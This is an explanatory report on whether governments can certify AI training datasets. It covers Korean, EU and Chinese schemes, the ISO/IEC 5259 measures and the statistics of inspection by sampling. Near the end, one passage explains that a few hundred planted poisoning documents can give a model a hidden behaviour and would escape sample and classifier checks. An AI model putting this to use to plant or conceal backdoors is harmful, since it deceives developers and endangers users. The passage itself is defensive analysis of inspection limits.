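# Government Certification of the Quality and Safety of AI Training Datasets

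## What a dataset certificate is and what it would claim

Training data is all the material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a chatbot, image recogniser or hiring tool, learns. Faults in the data tend to carry over to the system, so a model that learns from mislabelled X-rays will misread X-rays. Governments already write standards for training data, inspect some of it and pay for some of it. Under certification, an authorised body would examine a dataset and formally state that it meets set criteria, roughly as a testing house does for a gas boiler. Whether that is a good idea depends heavily on what the body would vouch for, which could range from knowing where the data came from to the safety of a model built with it.

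### How a model learns from data

A model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. For a language model, a program feeds in text and hides the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true token. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and a fair number of the errors and prejudices in the text. Each document's influence is spread thinly over the parameters, so nobody can recover all the training data from a finished model.

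This first and largest stage is called pre-training. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, either by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a person or program scores the attempts. Reinforcement learning is awkward to certify because much of the training data consists of the model's own attempts, which don't exist until training begins. Before then, an inspector can examine only the tasks and the scoring rules.

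South Korea's release of state-funded data in August 2026 illustrates the range and scale of such datasets. The 29 datasets hold about 1.56 trillion tokens, in theory enough to train a model of 70 to 80 billion parameters, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's note *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026). They range from bulk text for pre-training to "red-teaming" data, which developers use to probe a model for harmful answers.

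### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, or a company that buys a set of labelled images, knows much less about the data than the seller does. Economists call this asymmetric information, and it can drive good products out of a market. Suppose a careful dataset costs 100 to make and is worth 120 to a buyer, while a careless one costs 40 and is worth 50. A buyer who cannot tell them apart, and who thinks half of them are careful, will pay at most 85. At that price the careful firm loses money and stops selling. Buyers realise that only careless data is left, and the price falls to 50. If buyers trusted a certificate that identified careful datasets, the careful firm could charge more for its data. South Korea's science ministry had a similar aim when it launched a data quality certificate in 2023. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT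 Launches Full-Scale Data Quality Certification System* reports that the ministry expected the scheme to encourage better data and stimulate trade in it. People denied a job or a loan because of a model's output are in a worse position than any buyer, because they never had a contract to negotiate.

Developers have reasons to keep their data closed. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, heard from four experts on data transparency in February 2024. Its *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024) records two main worries, the loss of trade secrets and the exposure of personal data, and adds in a footnote that the law on copyright and AI is unclear. A developer who publishes a list of sources may be giving evidence to a plaintiff. One speaker, from the US health department, thought that regulators could address the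 worry about trade secrets by asking industry only "where the store is located" and not for its contents. Certification offers another approach, in which an inspector examines the data in confidence and outsiders see only the verdict. Outsiders who could not trust the developer would then have to trust the inspector.

Opening the data would not remove the problem, because somebody would still have to inspect it. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need about 30,000 years to read the Korean release. Users who find faults often keep quiet about them. For *SIEVE*, Mbodji, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 software researchers and three AI engineers about public datasets of computer code. Teams often put work into a dataset, found it poor and dropped it without telling anyone. They tended to hear of licensing problems from colleagues, talks or reviewers.

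### What makes a certificate different

A dataset certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a named version of a dataset meets stated criteria. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of an international expert group, defines certification more broadly, as an independent body attesting that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet specified requirements, usually by issuing a mark or label. The mark's value depends on standards bodies to write the requirements, certifiers to check that they are met, and accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, to check the certifiers, typically with some government oversight.

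Datasets change as links die, owners withdraw material, and engineers add and filter data, so the definition refers to a specific "version". Mbodji and colleagues propose a certificate for code datasets that covers one yes-or-no property of one version, identified by a digital fingerprint. In their worked example, the property is whether a software project builds without failing, and the sponsor will accept failures in up to 0.5% of projects. Checkers draw 2,500 projects at random and find that seven fail, or 0.28%. The certificate gives a range of 0.13% to 0.48% for the true failure rate at 95% confidence, and the verdict is "clean" because the whole range is below 0.5%. However, the formula in the same paper puts the top of the range at about 0.8%, which would leave the verdict at "pending" until more checks came in. Readers of the certificate can see which data the checkers examined, for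 what property, and how sure they are. The certificate does not cover licences or malicious code, and the sponsor would have to order separate checks for those.

Several other instruments do a neighbouring job, and governments use all of them.

A standard is a document of requirements or methods, such as the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. The existence of a standard is not evidence that anyone's data meets it. Guidance, such as the *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute, is even looser than a standard.

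A disclosure is the developer's own account of the data. Examples include the public summary of training data that the EU AI Act requires for general-purpose models and the "dataset cards" on sharing sites. Disclosures are useful, but no independent party has confirmed them, and they often lack detail. Mbodji and colleagues cite a study of 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, the largest such site, which found that only 30.9% of dataset repositories had a non-empty card, although those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. In the cards for the most popular datasets, the section on biases and limitations averaged about 2% of the text.

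An audit is an examination that ends in findings. MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026) describes an August 2026 report in which South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection identified serious gaps in how ministries had managed AI training-data projects, but did not pass or fail anyone. An inspection can also end without a certificate. *"바우처 사업 데이터 품질 강화"...진흥원, 점검 체계 정비* (방, 2026) describes how the Korea Data Industry Promotion Agency will check data that small firms build with state vouchers. The supplier will check its own work, software will scan it, and quality experts will review the result. The agency does this to protect what it has paid for.

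Finally, a licence is a permission. The owner of a text can license it to a developer, and a state could in principle license a company to train or sell models. A certificate permits nothing by itself, but a government can make it a condition of a licence, a subsidy or a public contract. Anyone who wants one of these then needs the certificate, and whoever issues it can exclude applicants by refusing it.

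### The dataset, the process and the system

Certifiers can examine a fixed dataset, the process a company uses to make its datasets, or the finished AI system. The phrase "certified AI", used loosely, does not distinguish among these, and companies do not always make clear in their announcements which one was certified.

Process certificates are the easiest to find. SGS's *World's First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management* (2025) announces that SGS, a testing company, had certified AI Clearing, a firm that analyses infrastructure projects. The certificate covers how the firm manages data quality, not the quality of any particular dataset. Muhayu, a Korean company that sells AI recruitment tools, received an ISO 9001 certificate in July 2025. The certificate covers its internal quality management, according to KoreaTechDesk's *Muhayu Becomes First Korean AI Hiring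 Startup to Achieve ISO 9001 Certification*. An applicant ranked by Muhayu's software cannot learn anything from the certificate about the examples used to train it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group similarly complained that early AI management standards concentrate on how an organisation makes decisions and don't specify whether its aim is safety, efficiency or profit.

Suppose a company wants to use 50,000 old job applications, each labelled "invited" or "rejected", to train a model that ranks new applicants. A process certifier finds written instructions, two people checking every label and a log of every change, and passes the process. A dataset certifier compares a sample of the records with the original files, finds that 99.6% match, and passes the dataset. A tester then gives the trained model pairs of applications that are identical except for a two-year gap to look after a child.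 The model ranks the applicants with the gap far lower, so the system fails. Managers in those years had turned such people away, and the model learned to do the same from accurate records.

A ranking tool can also do well when the process and the dataset fail. Suppose a second company keeps no proper log and many of its records lack dates, so both fail. Before training, its engineers replace most of the records with better ones they have bought, and the ranking tool does well in the test. For someone buying a single dataset, the dataset certificate is the relevant one. A customer who will receive a new version every month has more use for evidence about the process, since last month's pass does not apply to the new version.

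Some certifiers now try to cover the whole life cycle of an AI product. In August 2026, the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a South Korean standards body, began offering a certificate for AI in manufacturing. According to *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행* (홍, 2026), the certificate covers data collection, model development and operation in the factory, because TTA wanted to check more than part of the data or a single function. One of the standards behind it, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, covers the testing of AI systems. The Korean research institute ETRI reports that it led work on an international testing standard of this kind, which includes data quality, model performance and bias.

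### Does any state certify training data today?

South Korea comes closest to having such a certificate. Its Data Industry Act, in force since April 2022, provides for a certificate of data quality. The science ministry designates the bodies that issue it, and they have certified structured data, such as tables, since November 2023. GCA's *Expanding data quality certification to include unstructured data* (2024) reports that in July 2024 the ministry announced an extension to unstructured data, such as images and text, and separately to data management systems. The scheme therefore now treats the dataset and the process for managing it as different things to certify. MLex's *South Korea publishes guidelines on data-quality certification processes* (2025) notes official guidelines for applicants from February 2025.

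The certifiers look at completeness, validity, consistency, accuracy, accessibility and uniqueness, and grade by the share of data that conforms: A for 99%, B for 97%, C for 95%. These figures come from Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Capital Obtains 'A Grade' in Data Quality Certification*, and the case in that article shows how general the scheme is. The lender won its A for 177.4 billion records in the system that runs its loans and accounts, which is ordinary business data. (If the rate counts records, an A would still leave room for about 1.8 billion faulty ones.)

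Training datasets have also received the certificate. Venture Square's *SeeLab Acquires Data Quality Certification 'Class A'* reports that the certifier Wise Stone found no errors in about 20,000 labeled synthetic image objects of cars and logos. Venture Square's *Pluto Wins Korea Data Industry Promotion Agency Award* reports that TTA gave a Class A to a dataset of step-by-step reasoning in Korean, a kind of data developers use in post-training.

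One country has a state-backed certificate that a training dataset can obtain, under a scheme that covers data of every kind and grades errors. At the end of 2026, no government appears to issue a general certificate that a training dataset is safe, or that a model built on it will be. Assessors under China's inspection rules use a similar method, sampling training data and counting the faults, but as part of a security assessment of an AI service. The EU AI Act likewise treats data quality as one of the duties attached to a high-risk system.

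### Five claims a certificate might make

A certifier could put its name to claims of very different strength. They run here from the easiest to support to the hardest.

1. **The data's origin is on record.** This is a claim about provenance: where the data came from, who changed it and on what terms others may use it. The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group whose director spoke at the NAIAC briefing, has proposed a list of such facts, including the source, legal rights, date and method of generation, and intended use. A certifier can check that the record is complete and compare parts of it with contracts and logs. A full record of a bad source would still pass.

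2. **Listed material is absent.** If the list consists of known files, software can search the whole dataset for exact copies. It gets harder when the list describes meanings, such as incitement or instructions for a weapon, because somebody has to judge each borderline item and nobody can read everything. A sample can show that such material is rare. It cannot show that there is none. And someone has to write the list, which is a technical job for stolen passwords and a political one for opinions.

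3. **The data is accurate and representative for a stated use.** Accuracy needs something to compare the data with, and representativeness needs a description of the people or cases that the model will meet. Chest scans from one city hospital may suit that hospital and mislead a rural clinic. Representativeness is missing from the six Korean indicators, so a dataset could earn an A and leave out half the population.

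4. **This model learned from this data.** Here the certifier moves from a file to an event. A developer could have a clean dataset certified and then train on something else, or on the clean set plus a great deal more. Ruling that out takes evidence about the training run itself, and the word "only" is the hard part: proof that the certified data went in does not show that nothing else did.

5. **The model will behave safely.** This is a prediction, and the data is only one of the things on which it depends. The training method, the post-training, the instructions users give and the tools the model can reach all matter too. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told the NAIAC briefing that tests of finished models were not yet mature enough to guarantee trustworthy results, so that knowing the training data remained essential. That is a good reason to want the data examined. It does not follow that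 an examination of the data can supply the guarantee that the tests could not.

Establishing one of these claims does not necessarily establish another. A model might behave well even if nobody recorded where its data came from, and a dataset might satisfy the first three claims and still produce the hiring tool that marks down parents. A certifier must say which claim it has established, because a buyer who sees only the word "certified" will probably assume it means the last.

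## How standards define and measure data quality

To certify that a dataset is accurate and representative for its use, a certifier needs definitions of those terms and a way to measure them. Standards bodies have published many definitions but have been slower to explain the measurement. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act now uses some of the same terms in its requirements, but nobody has to meet those requirements before December 2027.

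### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

ISO and IEC, which bring together national standards organisations, publish the main international standard on data for machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) is the first of five published parts and supplies the vocabulary. It defines data as having quality if "the data meet the organization's data requirements for a specified context". The organisation that uses the data therefore sets the requirements. A firm with low requirements can have high-quality data under this definition, and the same file can meet one firm's requirements but not another's. A government that wanted its certificate to mean the same thing everywhere would have to write the requirements itself.

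Part 2 contains the measures. ISO/IEC's final draft of Part 2 (2024) has 23 quality characteristics. Five are properties of the data itself: accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness. Others, such as availability and portability, depend partly or wholly on the computer system that holds the data. Nine, including balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness, are additions to an older list for ordinary databases. The European standards bodies adopted the text without changes in May 2025, according to the foreword to ISO/IEC's European edition of Part 2 (2025).

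Part 3 sets requirements for a data quality management system, the arrangements a company uses to plan, check and improve its data. It leaves out detailed processes, methods and measurement, so that companies of any size can fit it to their own work. ISO/IEC's summary of Part 3 (2024) recommends it as a foundation for assurance by third parties or by the company itself. SGS certified the infrastructure firm AI Clearing to Part 3.

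Part 4 gives practical guidelines for labelling the examples in supervised learning, where a model learns from questions paired with answers. It also covers unsupervised learning, where the data has no labels, and reinforcement learning. Part 5 is for boards and senior managers. ISO/IEC's summary of Part 5 (2025) describes its subject as the "why" and "who" of data quality, leaving the "how" to other parts. A sixth part, on how to display the results of measurement, was out for ballot in February 2026.

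Three of the five published parts cover how an organisation operates. Only Part 2 covers how to measure the data, and it sets no general pass mark. Governments that wanted pass marks have had to choose their own. South Korea's certificate requires 95% conformity for its lowest grade, and China's inspection rules also have numerical thresholds.

### From a definition to a score

Most of the measures take the form X = A/B, where A is the number of items that meet a requirement and B is the number it applies to. If 1,000 customer records need a valid postcode and 970 have one, the score is 0.97. Somebody has to decide what counts as meeting the requirement.

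*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat et al., 2026) reviews the data-level measures in ISO/IEC 5259 and an older standard on which it builds. It finds that companies hardly use these measures, because the standards often leave open how to apply them. Syntactic accuracy, for example, is the share of values that are well formed, but the standard does not explain how to tell whether a value is well formed. The paper sorts the measures by what a user needs to apply them. A program can count blank cells with nothing but the data. To check whether temperatures fall in a valid range, it also needs the range, which an expert can set or the program can learn from a clean reference dataset. Other measures need human judgement every time and cannot be automated. The representativeness ratio is one of these, which is a problem because complaints that a model discriminates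 often begin with the question of who was in the data.

Jung and colleagues wrote software for 20 of the measures and tested it by damaging good data. In a table of 1,000 hospital records, they replaced half the values in a column with other values from the same column, so that a hospital might end up with another hospital's telephone number. Syntactic accuracy fell by only 0.004, because every number was still a valid number. A measure that uses a language model to compare each value with the rest of its record fell by 0.567. The researchers estimated that this measure would need about two weeks for a table of 41 million taxi trips, while the other measures each took less than two minutes. One measure improved as typing errors made the data worse. It gives higher scores to columns whose values are all different, which makes sense for identity numbers, but typing errors also create new values.

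A further test used synthetic records of about 745,000 patients and a model that predicts which of them had a fall. On clean data, the model had an 88% chance of giving a higher risk to a patient who fell than to one who did not. With errors in half the cells of the affected columns, the chance dropped to 78%, and several quality scores also dropped. This gives only limited support for certifying training data, because the researchers trained the model on clean records and added errors only to the data on which they tested it. They showed that bad inputs give bad predictions, but not that a training set with low scores gives a bad model.

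In the same test, "record completeness", the share of records with no blank fields, was zero even before the researchers damaged the data, because every patient had at least one empty field. A certifier who set a pass mark of 95% on that measure would have rejected data that was good enough to train the model.

### One dataset, two uses

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, has published its own formulas for 18 measures of data quality. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) gives a small worked example of each. A similar example is a made-up set of ten photographs of road surfaces, each labeled "damaged" or "sound". After the photographs come in, an inspector visits every site and measures the deepest hole.

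| Photo | Road | Label | Deepest hole | Exact location recorded | Days until available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motorway | Sound | 0 cm | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | Motorway | Damaged | 6 cm | Yes | 10 |
| 3 | Motorway | Sound | 1 cm | No | 20 |
| 4 | Motorway | Sound | 0 cm | Yes | 2 |
| 5 | Motorway | Damaged | 7 cm | No | 12 |
| 6 | City street | Sound | 3 cm | Yes | 1 |
| 7 | City street | Damaged | 8 cm | Yes | 5 |
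| 8 | City street | Sound | 4 cm | No | 15 |
| 9 | City street | Damaged | 1 cm | Yes | 25 |
| 10 | Country lane | Sound | 3 cm | No | 28 |

A roads agency and the developer of a cycling app both want to train a model on these photographs. The agency is planning next year's resurfacing for cars, and the developer wants to warn riders about holes ahead.

**Accuracy** is the degree to which data matches the true value, measured as the number of correct labels divided by the number checked. The agency counts a road as damaged if a hole is at least 5 cm deep. By that rule, only photo 9 is mislabeled, perhaps because somebody mistook a shadow for a hole, and accuracy is 90%. The app uses a 2 cm threshold because a 3 cm hole can throw a cyclist. By that rule, photos 6, 8 and 10 are also mislabeled, and accuracy is 60%.

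**Completeness** is the degree to which the data has all the values the user needs. The agency needs the photograph, the type of road and the label, and the data has all 30 of those values. The app also needs the exact location, which four records lack, so the data has 36 of the 40 values it needs, or 90%. Counting complete records instead of values would give 60%.

**Relevance** is whether the data suits the task, which someone who knows the task has to judge. Every photograph is relevant to the agency, but half of them show motorways, where cyclists may not ride, so those are of no use to the app.

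**Representativeness** is how well the data reflects what ISO/IEC calls the target population, the people or things about which the user wants to draw conclusions. A simple score is 1 minus half the sum of the differences between each road type's share of the photographs and its share of the user's network, or 1 − ½Σ|p − q|. Jung and colleagues compare categories this way to measure consistency, but it is not ISO/IEC's representativeness ratio. The agency's network is 50% motorway, 40% street and 10% lane, exactly like the photographs, so it scores 100%. The app's network is 40% street and 60% lane, while its five usable photographs are 80% street and 20% lane. Both shares differ by 0.4, so it scores 60%.

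**Timeliness** is how soon data becomes available after the event it describes. ETSI measures it as the share of records that arrive within a time limit. That limit is 30 days for the agency and three days for the app.

| Characteristic | Roads agency | Cycling app |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Completeness | 100% | 90% |
| Relevance | 100% | 50% |
| Representativeness | 100% | 60% |
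| Timeliness | 100% | 30% |

If a certifier required 90% on every measure, the same photographs would pass for the agency and fail for the app. The app's result also depends on which photographs the certifier counts. If the certifier leaves out the motorways, label accuracy for the app falls from 60% to 20%. A certificate that gave a score without stating the intended use and the method of counting would be almost meaningless.

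Real datasets are harder to measure because there is seldom an inspector to visit every site. ETSI applied its formulas to a well-known extract from the 1994 US census that researchers use to train models to predict income. It could not establish how accurate the incomes were without something like tax records to compare them with. Missing values appear in the file as question marks, so a program that looked only for empty cells would have found none. The extract contains all five racial categories of the time, so it scored 100% on "coverage", the share of required categories that appear in the data, but it would have scored the same with only one person in each.

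ETSI also found that 10.9% of the women in the extract had a high income, against 30.6% of the men. The ratio is 0.36, far below the 0.8 that many people treat as a warning sign, and ETSI reports it as a bias in representation. But the figures may be a correct record of who earned what in 1994. An economic historian would want to keep them as they are, while a bank training a model to approve loans might not. The ratio is the same for both uses, so it cannot settle whether the data should match actual incomes or be adjusted to reduce the disparity.

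### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers have made several of these characteristics legal requirements. Article 10 covers high-risk AI systems that involve training a model on data. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, marking students' work and law enforcement, and systems that serve as safety components in products such as machinery or medical devices. For high-risk systems that involve no training, the rules apply only to the test data. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate provisions, including the requirement for a public summary of training data.

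The central requirement, in Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act, is that datasets be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". It applies to training data, validation data, which developers use to compare versions of a model, and testing data, which they keep for the final evaluation. James Davenport, who chairs the working group drafting the European standard on the subject, sets out the full article in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025).

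The word "sufficiently" allows for the fact that no sample matches its population perfectly. How close the match must be depends on the purpose, and the article gives no figure. "To the best extent possible" is a standard of effort. Under a literal reading, a company with 2% wrong labels could comply if it had made every reasonable check, while one with 0.5% could fail because it had skipped an easy and obvious one. A certifier would therefore need to know more than the error rate to judge compliance.

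Paragraph 3 also requires the data to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and paragraph 4 extends this to the place and setting of use. Paragraph 2 requires the provider, the company responsible for the AI system, to manage the data properly, including its origin, labelling, cleaning, underlying assumptions, possible biases and known gaps.

The article limits what a certificate for a single dataset could do in two ways. First, a provider may meet the criteria with a combination of datasets, so a collection of scans from women only could fail on its own but comply when combined with another dataset. Second, the duty falls on the maker of the system, who knows what it is for. A company that sells data to 50 customers may know none of their purposes. At most, it could obtain a certificate for one stated purpose, and each customer would then have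 to show that it had the same purpose.

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, and a 2025 timetable from the Council of the EU still shows that date. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

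### The draft European standard

Companies will want something more definite than "sufficiently". In Europe, that usually comes from a harmonised standard, which the EU cites in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. In 2023, the European Commission asked for standards for the AI Act by April 2025, a deadline it later moved to August 2026.

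The draft on data is prEN 18284, *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. Work on it began on September 5, 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. The draft covers any data for use with any AI technology. It is to contain requirements for how companies create and manage datasets, as well as metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It therefore combines topics that ISO/IEC split among several parts.

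Davenport's slides show the draft's structure as of June 2025. The draft begins with governance and planning, then covers raw data and, separately, annotations such as labels. Later clauses cover a dataset's release, maintenance, retirement and use in AI. Under one rule on use, testing data should be independent in meaning from the training data. Two photographs of the same pothole from different angles are different files, but either one is an easy test for a model trained on the other. The draft refers to a separate cybersecurity standard for poisoning, the deliberate insertion of harmful training data, and to a separate bias standard for removing bias, so a certifier who used prEN 18284 alone could miss much about both.

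The committee left aside paragraph 5 of Article 10, which allowed providers, on strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Davenport explained that the paragraph was a permission, not a requirement, and that the committee had little earlier work to draw on. He asked how anyone would standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary". The phrase "sufficiently representative" is similarly hard to standardise, but the committee has to cover it.

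Progress on prEN 18284 has been slow. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, reported in February that members had gone through the draft at a three-day workshop in Delft. They hoped to send it to the Commission by June 15, before a public enquiry. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities published by Portail Qualité, still listed prEN 18284 as under development. It listed EN 18286, a companion standard on quality management, as published only months after its draft had failed a vote, so the last stages can go quickly.

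In the meantime, companies can use the European edition of ISO/IEC 5259-2, but its adoption as a European standard does not by itself create a presumption of compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) explains how Article 10 relates to the international standards but contains no requirements that a certifier could check.

### Collections with no single purpose

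The criteria work for the road photographs because the agency can supply the information the formulas need: which roads it looks after, how deep a hole has to be and how long it can wait. A developer who gathers trillions of words from the web for a general language model has no equivalent information.

Representativeness is hard to judge because people will use the model to write poems, fix software and ask about their health, in dozens of languages and in proportions nobody can predict. If 1% of the text is in Swahili, that may be more than Swahili's share of the web but less than its speakers' share of the world's population. Whether 1% is too much or too little depends on which share the developer wants to match, and a developer could defend either choice.

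Accuracy is no easier to measure. A novel has no true value to compare it with. An encyclopaedia article from 1985 that describes Yugoslavia as a country is out of date but still useful as history. A forum post that claims vaccines contain microchips is false, but a model trained without any examples of the claim may be worse at responding to it. Completeness, as both ETSI and Jung and colleagues calculate it, needs a table with required columns, which the web doesn't have. Jung and colleagues supply many missing definitions by learning them from a clean reference dataset, but no such dataset exists for the web.

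A certifier can examine the developer's process for handling data. Part 4 of ISO/IEC 5259 covers unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and Part 3 applies to organisations of every kind. The developer of a general model can record where each batch of text came from, keep every version, log what its filters removed, check its labellers' work and name a person accountable for mistakes. Software can also count exact duplicates or files without a recorded source, whatever the dataset's purpose.

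This reply is sound, and it is probably the best these standards can offer for very large collections. But it shifts what is certified from the data itself to the developer's process. If one developer removes all medical forums from its data and another keeps them, both could pass if they document their reasons and follow their own rules. Their models might still give very different answers to a worried parent's medical question.

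A developer can divide the collection into sections with more specific purposes. Computer code can then be given tests that make no sense for poetry, and doctors can review medical text. Data also has a more specific purpose when a company adapts a general model for a particular job. A firm that fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants knows who the applicants are and can compare its fine-tuning and testing data with them. However, the model's pre-training data was not collected for any particular job, and the firm will usually have no access to it.

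## How inspectors test a dataset by sampling

Anyone who inspects a collection of a billion documents has to rely on samples, software or both. China has a detailed public procedure for this in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Inspectors count how often listed faults appear in the data, so they don't have to decide what a general collection is for.

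### The Chinese procedure

Before a company collects chatbot training data from a source (a website, supplier or open dataset), it must randomly sample the source and estimate how much of it is "illegal and unhealthy information". That term covers 29 listed risks, including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and breaching privacy or copyright. If the share is over 5%, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it samples each source again and must exclude any that is over 5%.

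The company then filters all the data it has kept. It can search for keywords, have people spot-check the data, or use a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as acceptable and unacceptable. The suggested keyword list has at least 10,000 entries and is updated weekly.

Inspectors then test whether the filtering worked. People examine at least 4,000 random items of each type of media (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be free of listed faults. Software also examines at least 10% of the data of each type, and at least 98% of that must pass. The data has to pass both checks.

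The source rule sets no minimum sample size, so a company that checks only a few pages may accept a bad source by chance. If 10% of a website's pages are bad and the company checks only 20, it has a 39% chance of finding at most one bad page and accepting the site. If it checks 200, the chance of accepting the site falls to about 1%. Inspectors later review at least 10% of the company's records of these checks, but the suggested method does not have them sample the sources again.

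The "T" in GB/T stands for the Chinese word for "recommended", so the standard is not binding by itself. However, it was written to support the filings that companies must make with the authorities for AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so these companies have a strong reason to follow it. The 5% rule and the duty to filter everything are in the main text. The sample sizes and the 96% and 98% pass marks are in an appendix marked "for reference", although a companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652, repeats them in its main text.

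The inspectors may work for the company they inspect. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which preceded the standard, allowed a company to assess itself or hire an outside agency. The company submitted the report with its filing, and its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign any self-assessment. The 2025 standard is also meant for companies, authorities and outside assessors. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release models.

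### What 4,000 items can show

Inspectors can measure common faults fairly well with a sample of 4,000 items. If they find 160 bad items, the measured pass rate is 96%. The standard error, the typical gap between a sample's result and the truth, is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 0.6 points at 95% confidence, so the true pass rate is probably between 95.4% and 96.6%. In a dataset of a billion pages, that range means 34 million to 46 million bad pages.

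That formula does not include the size of the dataset, so inspectors can measure the pass rate of a billion pages as precisely as that of a million with the same size sample. Opinion polls likewise do not need more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

The binomial distribution, which describes the number of bad items in a random sample, gives the chance that a dataset passes the hand check:

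| True share of bad items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4.0% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5.0% | 0.2% |

The check therefore very reliably distinguishes a dataset with 3% bad items from one with 5%. A dataset at the limit has about an even chance of passing, because inspectors compare the measured rate with 96% and make no allowance for sampling error. The certificate that Mbodji and colleagues propose for code datasets is stricter because the whole confidence range must be within the limit. A sample of 4,000 could then contain no more than about 137 faults.

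These figures depend on a random sample, in which every item is equally likely to be chosen. A company that assesses itself also draws its own sample, and outsiders cannot tell from the pass rate whether it did so fairly.

Pass rates also depend on what counts as an item, which the standard does not define. Suppose every web page in a dataset has ten paragraphs, and 8% of the pages contain one bad paragraph each. The data fails with a pass rate of 92% if inspectors count pages, but passes with a rate of 99.2% if they count paragraphs. A certifier would have to choose the unit in advance.

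A single pass rate also gives all faults equal weight. A page that promotes terrorism counts the same as one that infringes copyright, and all 160 permitted faults could be of the worst kind. Separate limits for different kinds of fault would solve this, but limits for rare faults would require much larger samples.

### Rare faults

If a fraction p of the items is bad, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad item is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the inspector recognises any bad item drawn.

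If inspectors find no faults in a sample of 4,000 items, they can certify with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.075% of the items in the dataset are bad, but not that none are. In a dataset of a billion documents, that limit would allow up to 750,000 bad ones. The limit is the largest share of bad items consistent with the sample at that confidence level, found by solving (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 for p. Dividing three by the sample size gives almost the same answer.

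If someone has planted 250 bad documents among the billion, the fraction p is 0.00000025, and a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing even one of them. In poisoning experiments, 250 documents have been enough to give a model a simple hidden behaviour. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to read about 12 million documents, which would take one person about 100 years at a document a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

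A pass rate is the wrong measure for a fault that does damage even in tiny amounts. Finding one of the 250 planted documents would not fail the dataset, because one fault in 4,000 still gives a pass rate of 99.975%. The software check covers 100 million documents, so it would probably include about 25 of the planted ones. The software might not recognise them, and even if it did, 25 faults in 100 million are far too few to bring the pass rate below 98%.

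The companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), describes two kinds of data poisoning. Attackers may add large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant data to make a model worse in general, or add data with a particular feature so that the model gives wrong answers in particular cases. The standard recommends that companies look for such data and repair or remove it. Assessors check the system logs to see whether a company has done this, but the item is optional and does not affect whether the company passes.

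The companion is stricter about fine-tuning data. Besides the 96% and 98% tests, inspectors draw at least 1,000 items, or 10%, from the filtered fine-tuning data and should find no known safety risk. A set with 4% bad items would almost certainly fail. But if only one item in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 would contain no bad items more than a third of the time.

Companies can check every example in a small dataset instead of sampling. GB/T 45654 requires a human reviewer to approve every labelled example used to make a model's answers safer. For other labelled data, people check a sample from each batch, and the company must discard the whole batch if they find illegal or unhealthy material. These checks are feasible because people or programs prepare labelled examples in batches, and there are far fewer of them than web pages.

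### When the software is wrong

If a random sample of 100 million items gives a result near 98%, the margin of sampling error is only about 0.003 percentage points. The result can still be badly wrong, because the classifier makes mistakes that a larger sample doesn't correct.

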